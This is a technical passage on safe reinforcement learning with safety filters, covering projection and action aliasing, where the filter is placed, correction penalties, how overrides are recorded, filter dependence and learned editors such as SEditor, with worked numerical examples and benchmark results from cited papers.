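Suppose u₁ is acceleration, u₂ is steering, the safe set is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the expected return after an action, up to a constant, is

Q(u) = −(u₁ − 2)² − 10u₂².

The robot benefits from accelerating at 2 and loses a lot by steering off its line. The best action overall is (2, 0), worth 0, but it is unsafe because its components add up to 2. The filter subtracts 0.5 from each component and executes (1.5, −0.5), worth −2.75. The best safe action is about (1.09, −0.09), worth −0.91. It is further from the proposed action, at a distance of 0.91 instead of 0.71, but it keeps the steering almost straight.

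The projection loses 1.84 here because Euclidean distance weights steering and acceleration equally, although a steering error reduces reward ten times as much as an acceleration error of the same size. The nearest safe action also changes if an engineer switches the steering command from radians to degrees without rescaling it. Weighting the squared steering difference by ten would give the best safe action in this example, but a designer rarely knows the right weights in every state. SEditor, a learned correction, instead measures distance by the loss in estimated value.

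Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, identified this problem for Q-learning, where the system has no separate policy network and takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. They recommend searching for the highest Q-value within the safe set, instead of finding the highest-valued action overall and then projecting it. They also argue that a filtered system never executes unsafe actions, so its Q-estimates for them may be meaningless, and the projection would then start from an arbitrary point. Searching within the safe set is harder to compute, however, because a neural network's Q-function can have many peaks, whereas the distance to a convex set has a single minimum.

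A policy network trained with the filter can avoid the loss of 1.84 without any change to the projection. It can learn to propose (1.09, −0.09), which the filter passes unchanged, or an unsafe action that projects to it, such as (1.59, 0.41). The loss is therefore learning loss, and the optimality result by Oh and colleagues still applies.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much return is lost when the policy has not had this chance to adapt. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, and the maximum return was 250. A policy trained without the filter earned 222.1 on its own and 200.2 once they added the filter. Training with the filter, safe starting states and a penalty on corrections raised the filtered return to 214.1, so at least 13.9 of the 21.9 lost was avoidable.

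Most of that improvement did not require training through the projection. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking the constraints earned 210.3 once the filter was added. On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the corresponding returns were 263.5 for the policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, 311.7 with the penalty, and up to 316.1 with the full method. A policy that already respects the constraints needs little correction, so it matters less that the nearest safe action is not the best one.

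### Many proposals, one executed action

The proposals (2, 0), (2.5, 0.5) and (3, 1) all project to (1.5, −0.5), because they lie on one line perpendicular to the boundary. The robot behaves the same way after each of them, so no amount of data can show that (2, 0) is closer to being safe than (3, 1). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Projection maps a whole region of unsafe actions to a single point at a corner of the safe set. For example, with the constraints u₁ ≤ 1 and u₂ ≤ 1, it changes every proposed action in which both components exceed 1 to (1, 1). If the action has only one component, a single constraint has the same effect. When the warehouse robot was 5 metres from the crate, projection changed every unsafe acceleration to about −0.94 m/s².

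Aliasing does most damage when the best action lies inside the safe set. Keep the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, but let the value be

Q(u) = −u₁² − u₂²,

so that the best action is (0, 0), which is safe. Suppose the policy currently proposes (2, 0) and training improves it by gradient steps, small changes in the direction that raises the value fastest. Without a filter, these steps would lead straight to (0, 0).

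With the filter, the robot executes (1.5, −0.5), where the gradient of Q is (−3, 1). To get the gradient with respect to the proposal, training multiplies this by the Jacobian of the projection, the matrix that describes how the executed action changes with the proposal. For this constraint, the Jacobian has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), so the product is (−2, 2). A step of size 0.1 therefore changes the proposal from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.2).

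Every later step also adds to u₂ what it subtracts from u₁, so the sum stays at 2 and the proposal never gets closer to the safe set. The proposal stops at (1, 1), where the robot executes (0.5, 0.5). The gradient at the executed action is (−1, −1), which points at the optimum, but multiplying it by the Jacobian gives (0, 0). The policy therefore stays at a value of −0.5, although a safe action with value 0 is available.

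The Jacobian has rank one, meaning that it passes on changes in only one direction, here the direction along the boundary. It deletes everything perpendicular to the boundary. Gros and colleagues derived the general form. When the constraints are linear, the Jacobian is

M = NNᵀ,

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along which the executed action can move without leaving the constraints it touches. In the example, N is the single column (1, −1)/√2. At a corner in two dimensions no such direction remains, so M is zero and the policy receives no signal at all.

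For curved boundaries, their formula has an extra term that can also weaken the remaining signal. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposed action is 4 units from its centre, only a quarter of the signal along the boundary is kept.

The same gradient steps succeed in the earlier example, where steering was heavily penalized. Starting from (2, 0), they lead to the proposal (1.59, 0.41), which is unsafe but projects to the best safe action. That action lies on the boundary of the safe set, so the policy only has to move along the boundary to find it. Whether aliasing reduces reward therefore depends largely on whether the best safe action is on the boundary or inside it.

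Gros and colleagues warn that leaving M out of the calculation generally gives a biased gradient. In the example with the optimum at (0, 0), leaving it out would help, since the raw gradient (−1, −1) would move the proposal from (1, 1) into the safe set. In the steering example, the raw gradient at the best safe action points outwards, so the proposal would keep drifting away from the safe set without changing what the robot does. Because one network produces the actions for all states, this drift could also disturb actions in other states.

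### Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) compare treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as the last layer of the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposed action, and training doesn't need the derivative of the projection. When the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic learns the value of the executed action, and training passes the gradient back through the projection, as in the steps above.

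The best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the policy or the environment, but aliasing affects the two cases differently. With the filter in the policy, the Jacobian removes part of the gradient at every unsafe proposal, which earlier work called the zero-gradient problem. With the filter in the environment, the same problem appears as a flat critic. The proposals (2, 0), (2.5, 0.5) and (3, 1) have the same consequences, so a correct critic gives them equal values.

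With an exact critic, both arrangements would give the same gradient in the example and get stuck at (1, 1). In practice the critic is a neural network, which tends to smooth the sharp change at the boundary. Some of the slope inside the safe set can then extend past the boundary and move the proposal toward the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do less harm when the filter is in the environment, because an imperfect critic's smoothing can mask it, whereas the Jacobian always loses rank.

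That protection can fail. Kushwaha and Biron placed their filter in the environment and trained ten policies to control a cart with a pole on top. Four never learned and had returns between 8 and 32, while the others had returns of about 136. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range in that run, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. The cart's action has only one component, so where the critic was flat, the policy had no other direction to learn in.

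For some algorithms, such as A2C, the choice between the two arrangements makes no difference. A2C uses a stochastic policy, which draws its actions at random, and a critic that estimates only the value of states. After each step, the algorithm compares the reward and the next state's value with the critic's estimate for the current state, and makes the proposed action more likely if the outcome was better than estimated and less likely if it was worse. Neither the reward nor the state values depend on whether the projection counts as part of the policy or the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting parameters, both arrangements produce identical updates throughout training.

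This result relies on a method by Gros and colleagues for projected stochastic policies. Projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set, so the executed action no longer has an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues show that training can still get an unbiased gradient by using the probability of the action the policy proposed and the value of the action executed.

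Random proposals can also help the policy escape the trap at (1, 1), because some of them may land inside the safe set and earn more. If each component varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8 per cent of proposals are safe. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none are, so the policy is as stuck as a deterministic one.

### Penalties on the distance to the safe set

The usual remedy is to make otherwise identical proposals differ by charging for the correction. With the filter in the environment, training subtracts

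w·‖u − φ(s, u)‖²

from the reward, where w is a chosen weight. At w = 0.1, the proposals (2, 0), (2.5, 0.5) and (3, 1) incur penalties of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. At the point (1, 1), where the policy was stuck, the penalty adds a gradient of (−0.1, −0.1), which is exactly the direction that the projection had deleted.

In principle, the penalty does not reduce return, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it and can still reproduce any behaviour that the filter allows. In practice, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the penalty's weight mattered. Their simulated drone earned 212.6, 214.1, 210.7 and 202.4 with weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. This is probably because policies explore by randomly varying their actions during training. If the best action is on the safety boundary, many of these variations are unsafe and incur the penalty, so a large weight favours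 actions well inside the boundary.

In Kushwaha and Biron's cart task, a penalty on a rescaled version of the distance, with a weight of 0.3, repaired all four failed runs, which then earned between 134 and 137. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially. In the benchmark where replacement did better than projection, Krasowski and colleagues found that a simpler penalty, subtracting reward whenever the filter engaged, also improved training.

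A reward penalty does not solve the problem when the filter is in the policy, because the Jacobian still removes the same part of the gradient. Researchers therefore add the squared distance directly to the objective that the policy network minimises, where its gradient bypasses the projection. Markgraf and colleagues call this the per-sample loss. It pulls an unsafe proposal towards the boundary, but the pull weakens as the distance shrinks and is zero at the boundary. In the example, it would move the proposal from (1, 1) towards (0.5, 0.5) and no further, unless a large or noisy step carried it across the boundary.

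Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic to move the policy inside the boundary of the safe set. This penalty critic estimates the total future penalty after a proposed action, and the policy maximises the ordinary critic's value minus this estimate. In their illustrations, both the penalty critic and the reward penalty moved the policy into the interior of the safe set, while the per-sample loss moved it only to the boundary. They attribute the difference to the long-term information in the penalties, since an action deeper inside the safe set may lead to fewer corrections later.

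This explanation seems incomplete. Aliased proposals lead to the same next state and therefore the same future penalties, so an exact penalty critic would not move the policy across the boundary either. The rounding effect of a neural network probably does, as it can with the ordinary critic. Once the proposal is safe, the projection leaves it unchanged, and the ordinary critic can guide the policy to the optimum. Information about future penalties then helps keep the policy away from states where the filter would intervene.

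### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements and their remedies on four tasks. In two, a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor had to reach and hold a balanced position in the middle of the safe set. In the navigation task, a point robot had to reach a goal among three obstacles. At least one obstacle was always between the start and the goal, so the best safe action was usually on the boundary. In the energy task, the policy controlled a battery and a heat pump to keep a building near a set temperature at low cost.

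They trained each method seven times and evaluated every trained policy on ten random seeds. For each remedy they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives mean returns for TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy, with each remedy at its best weight. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in environment, reward penalty | Filter in policy | Filter in policy, per-sample loss | Filter in policy, penalty critic |
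|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The filter is the same in every column within each task, so the differences are learning loss. Without remedies, placing the filter in the policy gave much lower returns than placing it in the environment in three of the four tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. On the quadrotor, the filter intervened about 200 times per episode when it was in the policy and 194 times when it was in the environment, so both policies proposed unsafe actions nearly all the time.

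Both policy-side remedies raised the return in every task. The penalty critic did better in the two balancing tasks and the energy task, and the per-sample loss did better in navigation. This fits the theory, since a remedy that stops at the boundary is enough when the best action lies on the boundary. In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies always matched or outperformed the reward penalty with the filter in the environment.

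The smaller differences are uncertain. In navigation, the standard deviations were around 20, although part of that spread comes from varying the obstacles' positions. The comparison is also biased towards the remedies, because each had four chances to produce a good result and the unmodified methods had only one.

Penalizing a policy for triggering the filter can reduce reward more than the interventions themselves do. On the pendulum, TD3 with the filter in the environment earned −11.5 without a penalty, −13.2 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and −45.5 with a weight of 2. At the largest weight, the filter never intervened in the tests, whereas the best pendulum policy in the table triggered about 17 interventions per episode.

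Both the benefit and the harm of penalties were clearer with A2C. On the pendulum, its return was −177.1 without a remedy, −24.6 with the best reward penalty and −7.1 with the best per-sample loss. The reward penalty improved the return from −66.1 to −50.3 on the quadrotor and from −14.1 to −13.4 in the energy task.

In navigation, the unmodified algorithm had the best return, at −19.5. Even at the most favourable weight of 0.1, the reward penalty lowered the return to −22.0 and the per-sample loss lowered it to −24.8. At a weight of 2, the reward penalty reduced the return to −56.1, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results in this task to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance. A robot that has to pass close to an obstacle to reach the goal is penalised for errors on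 the route it needs to take.

Placing the filter in the policy also slows training, because the algorithm must project every action in every batch of stored data and differentiate the result. With TD3, training took about 3.6 times as long as the environment version in navigation, where the safe set has a simple shape, and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and in the energy task. The reward penalty added almost no time.

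### Mappings that keep more of the signal

If the policy can adapt to the filter, the nearest safe action is not necessarily the best replacement, so some methods replace the projection with a mapping that is easier to learn through. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 algorithms on simulated robots, with ten training runs each. The constraints limited quantities such as motor power, which is simpler than guaranteeing lasting safety, but the learning problem is the same.

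One alternative, α-projection, moves an unsafe proposal towards a chosen centre of the safe set until it reaches the boundary. With the centre at (0, 0) and the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, the proposals (2, 0), (2.5, 0.5) and (3, 1) become (1, 0), (0.83, 0.17) and (0.75, 0.25), so they remain distinct. Proposals on the same ray from the centre, such as (2, 0) and (4, 0), still map to the same action. Every unsafe proposal also lands on the boundary, so gradient steps towards an optimum at (0, 0) would again stop at (0.5, 0.5).

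Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduced, shrinks the whole action range smoothly into the safe set. It maps (2, 0) to about (0.96, 0) and (4, 0) to a point slightly closer to the boundary, so no two proposals map to the same action and the gradient never disappears completely. The gradient does weaken, and at (2, 0) only about 7 per cent of the signal towards the centre remains. The mapping also changes proposals that were already safe, such as (0.5, 0), which becomes (0.46, 0), so the policy has to learn to compensate.

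Both mappings performed about as well as differentiating through the nearest-point projection and needed much less computation. In a running task with a power limit, where all methods used small batches of data, α-projection had a return of 7,245 and radial squashing 7,387. Projection in the policy had a return of 7,053, or 7,306 with a penalty. The simplest approach, with the filter in the environment, had a return of 5,826, or 6,787 with a penalty. Switching that approach from TD3 to soft actor-critic raised its return to 8,059 without a penalty, so the learning algorithm mattered more here than the mapping.

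Another option is to keep the nearest-point projection for execution but leave its derivative out of training. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) uses the critic to pick a better action within the safe set and then trains the policy to imitate it. In Kasaura and colleagues' tests, this worked well for a simple robot arm. In the running task with the power limit and normal batch sizes, it earned 6,213, compared with 8,255 for treating the filter as part of the environment without a penalty. It also took considerably longer to train.

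*FlowPG* (2024) replaces the projection with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that maps each proposed action to a different output. It describes the zero-gradient problem as most serious early in training, when an untrained policy is most likely to propose actions far outside the safe set.

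## What the policy learns when its actions are overridden

When a filter overrides the policy's action, the designer has to decide whether to store the proposed or the executed action in the training data, and with what reward. This choice affects how well the policy learns with the filter in place and whether it can still do the task without it.

### Four ways to record an override

The warehouse robot is again 5 metres from the crate at 4 m/s. The task policy proposes +2 m/s², the filter rejects this, and the backup brakes at −2. Half a second later, the robot is 3.25 metres from the crate and moving at 3 m/s. Suppose the step earned a reward of −0.2 for the energy used, and the designer charges a penalty of 1 for each override. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to store the step, all of which use the next state that the robot actually reached:

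| Option | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2 | −0.2 |
| Proposed action with penalty | +2 | −1.2 |
| Executed action | −2 | −0.2 |
| Both | +2 in one record, −2 in another | −1.2 and −0.2 |

If the next state is worth 40 and γ is 0.9, the critic's target is the stored reward plus 36. With the first option, the critic learns that accelerating is worth 35.8, which is correct as long as the filter stays in place. But braking is also worth 35.8, so training doesn't favor braking over accelerating. The penalty lowers the value of accelerating to 34.8, so braking then has the higher value.

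With the third option, the critic learns only that braking is worth 35.8. Its estimate for accelerating (+2) depends on how the network extrapolates from other data. If that estimate is 50, the policy will keep proposing +2, and overrides will never correct the error. Storing both records solves this, because the penalised record lowers the estimate. The planning shield by Banerjee and colleagues uses this option with a large penalty.

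### Why the learning algorithm matters

Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, can learn from any controller's actions. Braking at 4 m/s has the same effect whether the task policy or the backup applied the brakes, so the executed action is valid data for these algorithms.

On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the current policy drew the stored action itself. Suppose the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean μ = 2 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. An update moves μ in proportion to

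A·(a − μ)/σ²,

where a is the stored action and A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A typical draw is one standard deviation from the mean, so the factor multiplying A is 2 or −2. If the record contains the backup's action of −2, the factor is −16, and the update is eight times as strong. When A is negative, the update also pushes μ upwards, away from −2, so the next override has an even stronger effect.

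Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms and the executed action to suit off-policy ones, although in their benchmark the proposed action with a penalty did best on average. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

### Which actions the policy gets to try

Overrides also change which actions appear in the data. Suppose an untrained policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the robot's current state, only accelerations from −2 to about −0.94 are safe, so about 83 per cent of the proposals are too high. Projection changes these to −0.94, and a braking backup changes them to −2. Only about 15 per cent of proposals fall inside the safe range, so if the best action is −1.5, actions close to it rarely appear in the data.

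Replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions spreads experience evenly over the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this favours exploration over using what the policy has already learned. If the policy proposes −0.9, which is almost right, the replacement may make the robot brake fully. They also cite work on power systems by Ceusters and others, in which a fixed fail-safe action earned more reward than random replacement, so broader experience does not always help. Masking avoids the problem because the policy itself still chooses among the safe actions.

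### Agents that depend on the filter

A policy that trains behind a safety filter may never learn to avoid danger, because the filter always prevents the consequences. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* ("run time assurance" is the aerospace term for a safety filter). They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds for each configuration, and tested every trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

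One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the two approached each other. Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training:

- without a filter or a penalty
- without a filter, but with a penalty for violations
- with a filter, storing the proposed action
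- with a filter, storing the proposed action with a penalty for overrides
- with a filter, storing the executed action.

The table shows PPO agents' success rates, in per cent, on a two-dimensional docking task. The backup filter uses simulation to determine when to intervene, and the projection filter uses a barrier condition.

| Training | Backup filter on | Backup filter off | Projection filter on | Projection filter off |
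|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73 | 27 | 61 | 37 |
| No filter, penalty | 91 | 93 | 68 | 69 |
| Filter, proposed action | 92 | 34 | 96 | 23 |
| Filter, proposed action with penalty | 73 | 46 | 93 | 80 |
| Filter, executed action | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the filter from agents that had trained with it and no penalty cut their success rate sharply, from 92 to 34 per cent and from 96 to 23 per cent. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because the agents in the second row never trained with either filter, yet their success rate without one was 93 per cent in one set of runs and 69 per cent in the other.

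Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that this can only happen if they train with one. The first row casts doubt on the second claim, because those agents trained without a filter and still did much better with one, at 73 per cent against 27. Nothing in their training penalised them for breaking the speed limit, so much of the apparent dependence may come from the missing penalty rather than from the filter.

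Not all agents came to depend on the filter. In the three-dimensional docking task, agents trained with both the backup filter and a penalty succeeded in 89 per cent of tests with the filter on and 92 per cent with it off. On the pendulum task, nearly all agents scored between 980 and 990 out of 1,000 whether the filter was on or off.

The exception on the pendulum was PPO trained on the executed action, which earned 851 with the filter and 307 without it. SAC, also trained on the executed action, earned 985 in both cases, as expected of an off-policy algorithm. In the docking tasks, PPO trained on the executed action almost never succeeded. With one of the backup filters, the average correction was 12.8 in two dimensions and 19.5 in three, although thrust commands only range from −1 to 1. The proposals had drifted far outside the usable range, as would happen if updates pushed the policy's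 mean away from the backup's action. SAC succeeded in at most 11 per cent of docking tests however it was trained, so its results there are weak evidence about which action to record. Hamilton and colleagues note that the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

They rank the training methods mainly by how well the agent performs without the filter. By that measure, training with a penalty and no filter was the most consistent, and backup filters were better for learning than projection. They suggest that a backup filter leaves the agent more room to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment.

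The ranking changes when the projection filter stays on during testing, which is the more relevant comparison for over-conservatism. Agents trained with both the filter and a penalty then docked in 93 per cent of tests and took 512 steps on average. Agents trained with only the penalty docked in 68 per cent and took 794 steps on average.

In the three-dimensional docking task, penalised agents trained without a filter docked in 80 per cent of tests when they also ran without one. With a projection filter based on simulated backup trajectories, which intervened at every step, the same agents docked in 3 per cent. Changing how overrides are recorded could not make up for a filter this restrictive.

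### Snakes with and without a shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested dependence on a shield in a two-player version of Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to make the other snake crash into it. While the learner's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps for each exit from the next crossing. It then blocks every exit whose risk exceeds a threshold. If all of them exceed it, the shield leaves only the safest one open.

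The shield is a mask, so the agent never executes a blocked action and normally learns nothing about it. Könighofer and colleagues also trained agents with "informed" shields, which gave a reward of −100 for each blocked action. In every case, the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. The table shows results for an agent rewarded for taking risks, over 1,000 games in each condition, with the shield's threshold set at 1 per cent.

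| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

When tested without the shield, the agent that had trained without one won most often. The agents trained with the shield did better with the penalties but still won less often. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less from a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later than from a penalty for the collision itself. The shielded agents may also have done worse because they had never experienced the dangerous positions they got into once the shield was gone.

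With the shield on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games, and chance could explain most of these differences. Adding the shield only after training therefore did little or no harm to the first agent's results. This is probably because a mask lets the policy take its next-best allowed action, whereas a backup or projection selects an action regardless of its value.

### Treating an override as the end of the episode

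Some filters can't run after training, for example because they need too much computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, an algorithm designed to train a policy that can run safely without the filter.

SAILR estimates D(s, a), the discounted probability of eventual failure if the system takes action a and then follows the backup policy. It overrides a proposal only if

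D(s, a) − D(s, b) > η,

where b is the backup's action and η is a small threshold. The rule thus compares the proposal with the backup instead of applying a fixed limit to the risk. Suppose the robot is sliding on ice, and the risk is 0.30 if it brakes and 0.31 if it steers. A filter with a fixed limit of 0.1 would override the steering, even though braking is hardly any safer. With η = 0.02, SAILR would let the robot steer.

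When SAILR overrides an action, the backup takes the real system to safety, but the task policy's training data contain the proposed action, a reward of −1, and a transition to an imaginary state in which all later rewards are zero. In the warehouse example, the critic's target for accelerating would fall from 35.8 to −1. A policy trained on these data gains nothing by proposing a dangerous action and relying on the backup. An override is even worse for the policy than a real failure, which only sets later rewards to zero.

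This does not rule out any route that the filter would allow. The backup's own action always passes the check, because its difference from itself is zero. If the best route requires braking, the policy can learn to propose braking, as long as braking is one of its available actions.

Wagener and colleagues bound the reward that SAILR loses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training comes within ε of the best return in the altered process, the learned policy's return falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

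2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the discounted probability that the filter would override the comparison policy at some point. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the filter would override the best policy with probability 0.01, the first term is 2. A better estimate of the risk or a better backup can reduce P, and the algorithm can improve both with the data it collects.

If the risk estimates are exact and η = 0, the learned policy's discounted failure probability is at most the backup's plus ε. The same ε appears in the bound on return, which makes the guarantee demanding. A policy within 1 per cent of the highest possible return may have ε = 1, which makes the bound on failure probability at least 1 and therefore meaningless. In experiments with simulated robots, SAILR nevertheless learned policies that performed well and ran safely without the filter. It also had far fewer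 unsafe training runs than standard safe learning methods.

### How large the penalty should be

SAILR penalizes an override as heavily as losing all future reward. Most designers instead subtract a fixed penalty for each override and have to choose its size. Suppose a shortcut raises the return by 0.5 but triggers ten overrides. A penalty of 0.01 per override subtracts 0.1 in total, so the policy still takes the shortcut, but a penalty of 0.1 subtracts 1, so the policy avoids it.

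In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found a similarly narrow range for the penalty in a task where a robot has to reach the correct button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not affect how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its return fell drastically. Hamilton and colleagues used a single penalty size in each environment and left the effect of varying it to future work.

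Thumm and colleagues propose changing the action before it triggers an emergency stop. In their system, each action lasts for several control steps, and the filter checks at every step whether the robot could still stop safely. An action can therefore begin normally and end in abrupt braking. Their method simulates the whole action followed by a stop before the robot starts to move. If the simulation could end in a collision, one of two procedures changes the action:

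- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions until one passes the check.
- **Proactive projection** looks for the longest clear stretch of the straight line from the robot's position to its intended destination, and plans a movement to the end of that stretch.

If neither finds a safe movement, the robot takes a neutral action, such as a zero command. The original filter stays active throughout, so these changes do not weaken the safety guarantee.

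The tests covered four navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each. Proactive projection greatly reduced emergency stops but gave a slightly lower return than the ordinary filter. Proactive replacement helped less, because random sampling often failed to find a safe action. In a further task, a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. The ordinary filter triggered an emergency stop on 2.5 per cent of steps, and both proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25 per cent. The return stayed the same with replacement and fell slightly with projection.

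These figures count only emergency stops, but the proactive changes are also overrides, so the total intervention rate may have fallen by less. Fewer emergency stops did not raise the return in any of these tasks. Their main benefit was smoother movement, which is easier on the hardware and more comfortable for people nearby.

### Filtering during training or only afterwards

Rapid switching between proposal and override, which control engineers call chattering, can occur when a policy never trained with its filter. In the drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by the change in commands from one step to the next. They divided each change by the length of a step, squared the results, added them up and took the square root.

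The table compares policies for the simulated drone, whose maximum return was 250. The first two policies trained without the filter, and the second received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation. The others trained with the filter and a penalty on the squared size of each correction.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in commands, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
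| No filter, violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The two policies with the highest filtered returns could barely fly the course without the filter. They had learned to use the filter as part of the controller, which the theorem by Oh and colleagues allows. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but 3.4 lower than the best filtered return. Results without the filter varied widely between runs, and every policy sometimes broke the constraints when the filter was off.

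Training with the filter did not by itself reduce chattering. The commands changed less with the violation penalty and no filter than with the filter and a weight of 1. Larger penalties of either kind made the commands smoother.

Chattering also does not seem to be the main reason for the lost return. On the real drone, training with the filter and a penalty weight of 0.1 gave a return of 314.2, compared with 263.5 for training with neither the filter nor a penalty. The commands were about as jerky, with a change of 235 with the filter and penalty and 237 without them.

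Filtering during training takes more computing time. The simulated drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to exceed a return of 200 when it trained with the filter, a correction penalty and safe starting states. But each step took about five times as long, so reaching that return in simulation took more computing time overall. On a physical machine, the numbers of steps and constraint violations matter more than computing time. Policies trained with neither the filter nor a penalty broke the constraints on 83 per cent of training steps, compared with about 0.2 per cent for policies trained with the filter.

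## Learned correction and recovery policies

A planner can often find a better substitute action than a fixed backup policy, but it needs a model of the dynamics and time to search at every override. With a learned correction, most of the computation happens during training, and a network then outputs the substitute action directly. The network can be trained for reward as well as safety.

### An editor that pays for lost value

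Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, introduced SEditor, in which two networks choose each action together:

1. The utility maximiser, which is the task policy in this system, proposes an action â.
2. The safety editor reads the state and the proposal and outputs a change Δ.
3. The system adds 2Δ to the proposal, clips the result to the permitted range, and executes it as action a.

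Both networks have the same output range, so the factor of 2 lets the editor turn full acceleration into full braking. When the robot is far from any obstacle, the editor only has to output a change close to zero.

Two critics guide the training. Q estimates future reward, and Q_c estimates future constraint reward, which is −1 for each violation. The editor learns to maximise

λ·Q_c(s, a) − max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)).

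The second term is the value lost through the edit, and it is zero if the edited action is at least as good as the proposed one. The weight λ sets how heavily violations are penalized, and training adjusts it to meet a target violation rate, as in other Lagrangian methods.

Suppose the editor in the warehouse robot can leave a risky proposal unchanged, steer around the crate or brake. The table gives invented critic values for each option and the resulting score at three values of λ.

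| Executed action | Q | Q_c | Score, λ = 5 | Score, λ = 100 | Score, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal unchanged | 50 | −0.10 | −0.5 | −10 | −100 |
| Steer around the crate | 49 | −0.01 | −1.05 | −2 | −11 |
| Brake | 40 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The editor accepts the risk when the penalty for it is low, steers when the penalty is moderate, and brakes when it is very high. The distance from the proposed action does not affect this choice. In the steering example used for projection, an editor penalized for lost value would choose the best safe action, which loses 0.91, over the nearest safe action, which loses 2.75.

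The utility maximiser trains on the value of the edited action, so it can adapt to the editor. But its gradient passes through the editor, so an editor that maps many proposals to the same action could cause action aliasing, as projection does.

Q_c also accounts for violations many steps ahead. Yu and colleagues contrast this with earlier safety layers that used only the immediate cost of an action. With an accurate critic, the editor can start braking before a collision becomes inevitable.

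### How SEditor performed

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, and on two car-racing tasks. In Safety Gym, two kinds of robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, each at two levels of difficulty. The obstacles changed positions at the start of every episode, and the robots had no prior information about which states were unsafe.

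The target was 5×10⁻⁴ violations per step, or one every 2,000 steps, which is a fiftieth of the rate that the original benchmark experiments allowed. Yu and colleagues gave the robots a more precise distance sensor to make this rate achievable.

They compared SEditor with three Lagrangian methods and with unconstrained soft actor-critic (SAC). The strongest baseline was a Lagrangian version of SAC with a policy network twice the usual size, to match SEditor's two networks. They ran each method with nine random seeds. A method's score on each task was its success rate or return divided by that of unconstrained SAC. If a method exceeded the permitted violation rate, its score fell in proportion, so a method with twice that rate had its score halved.

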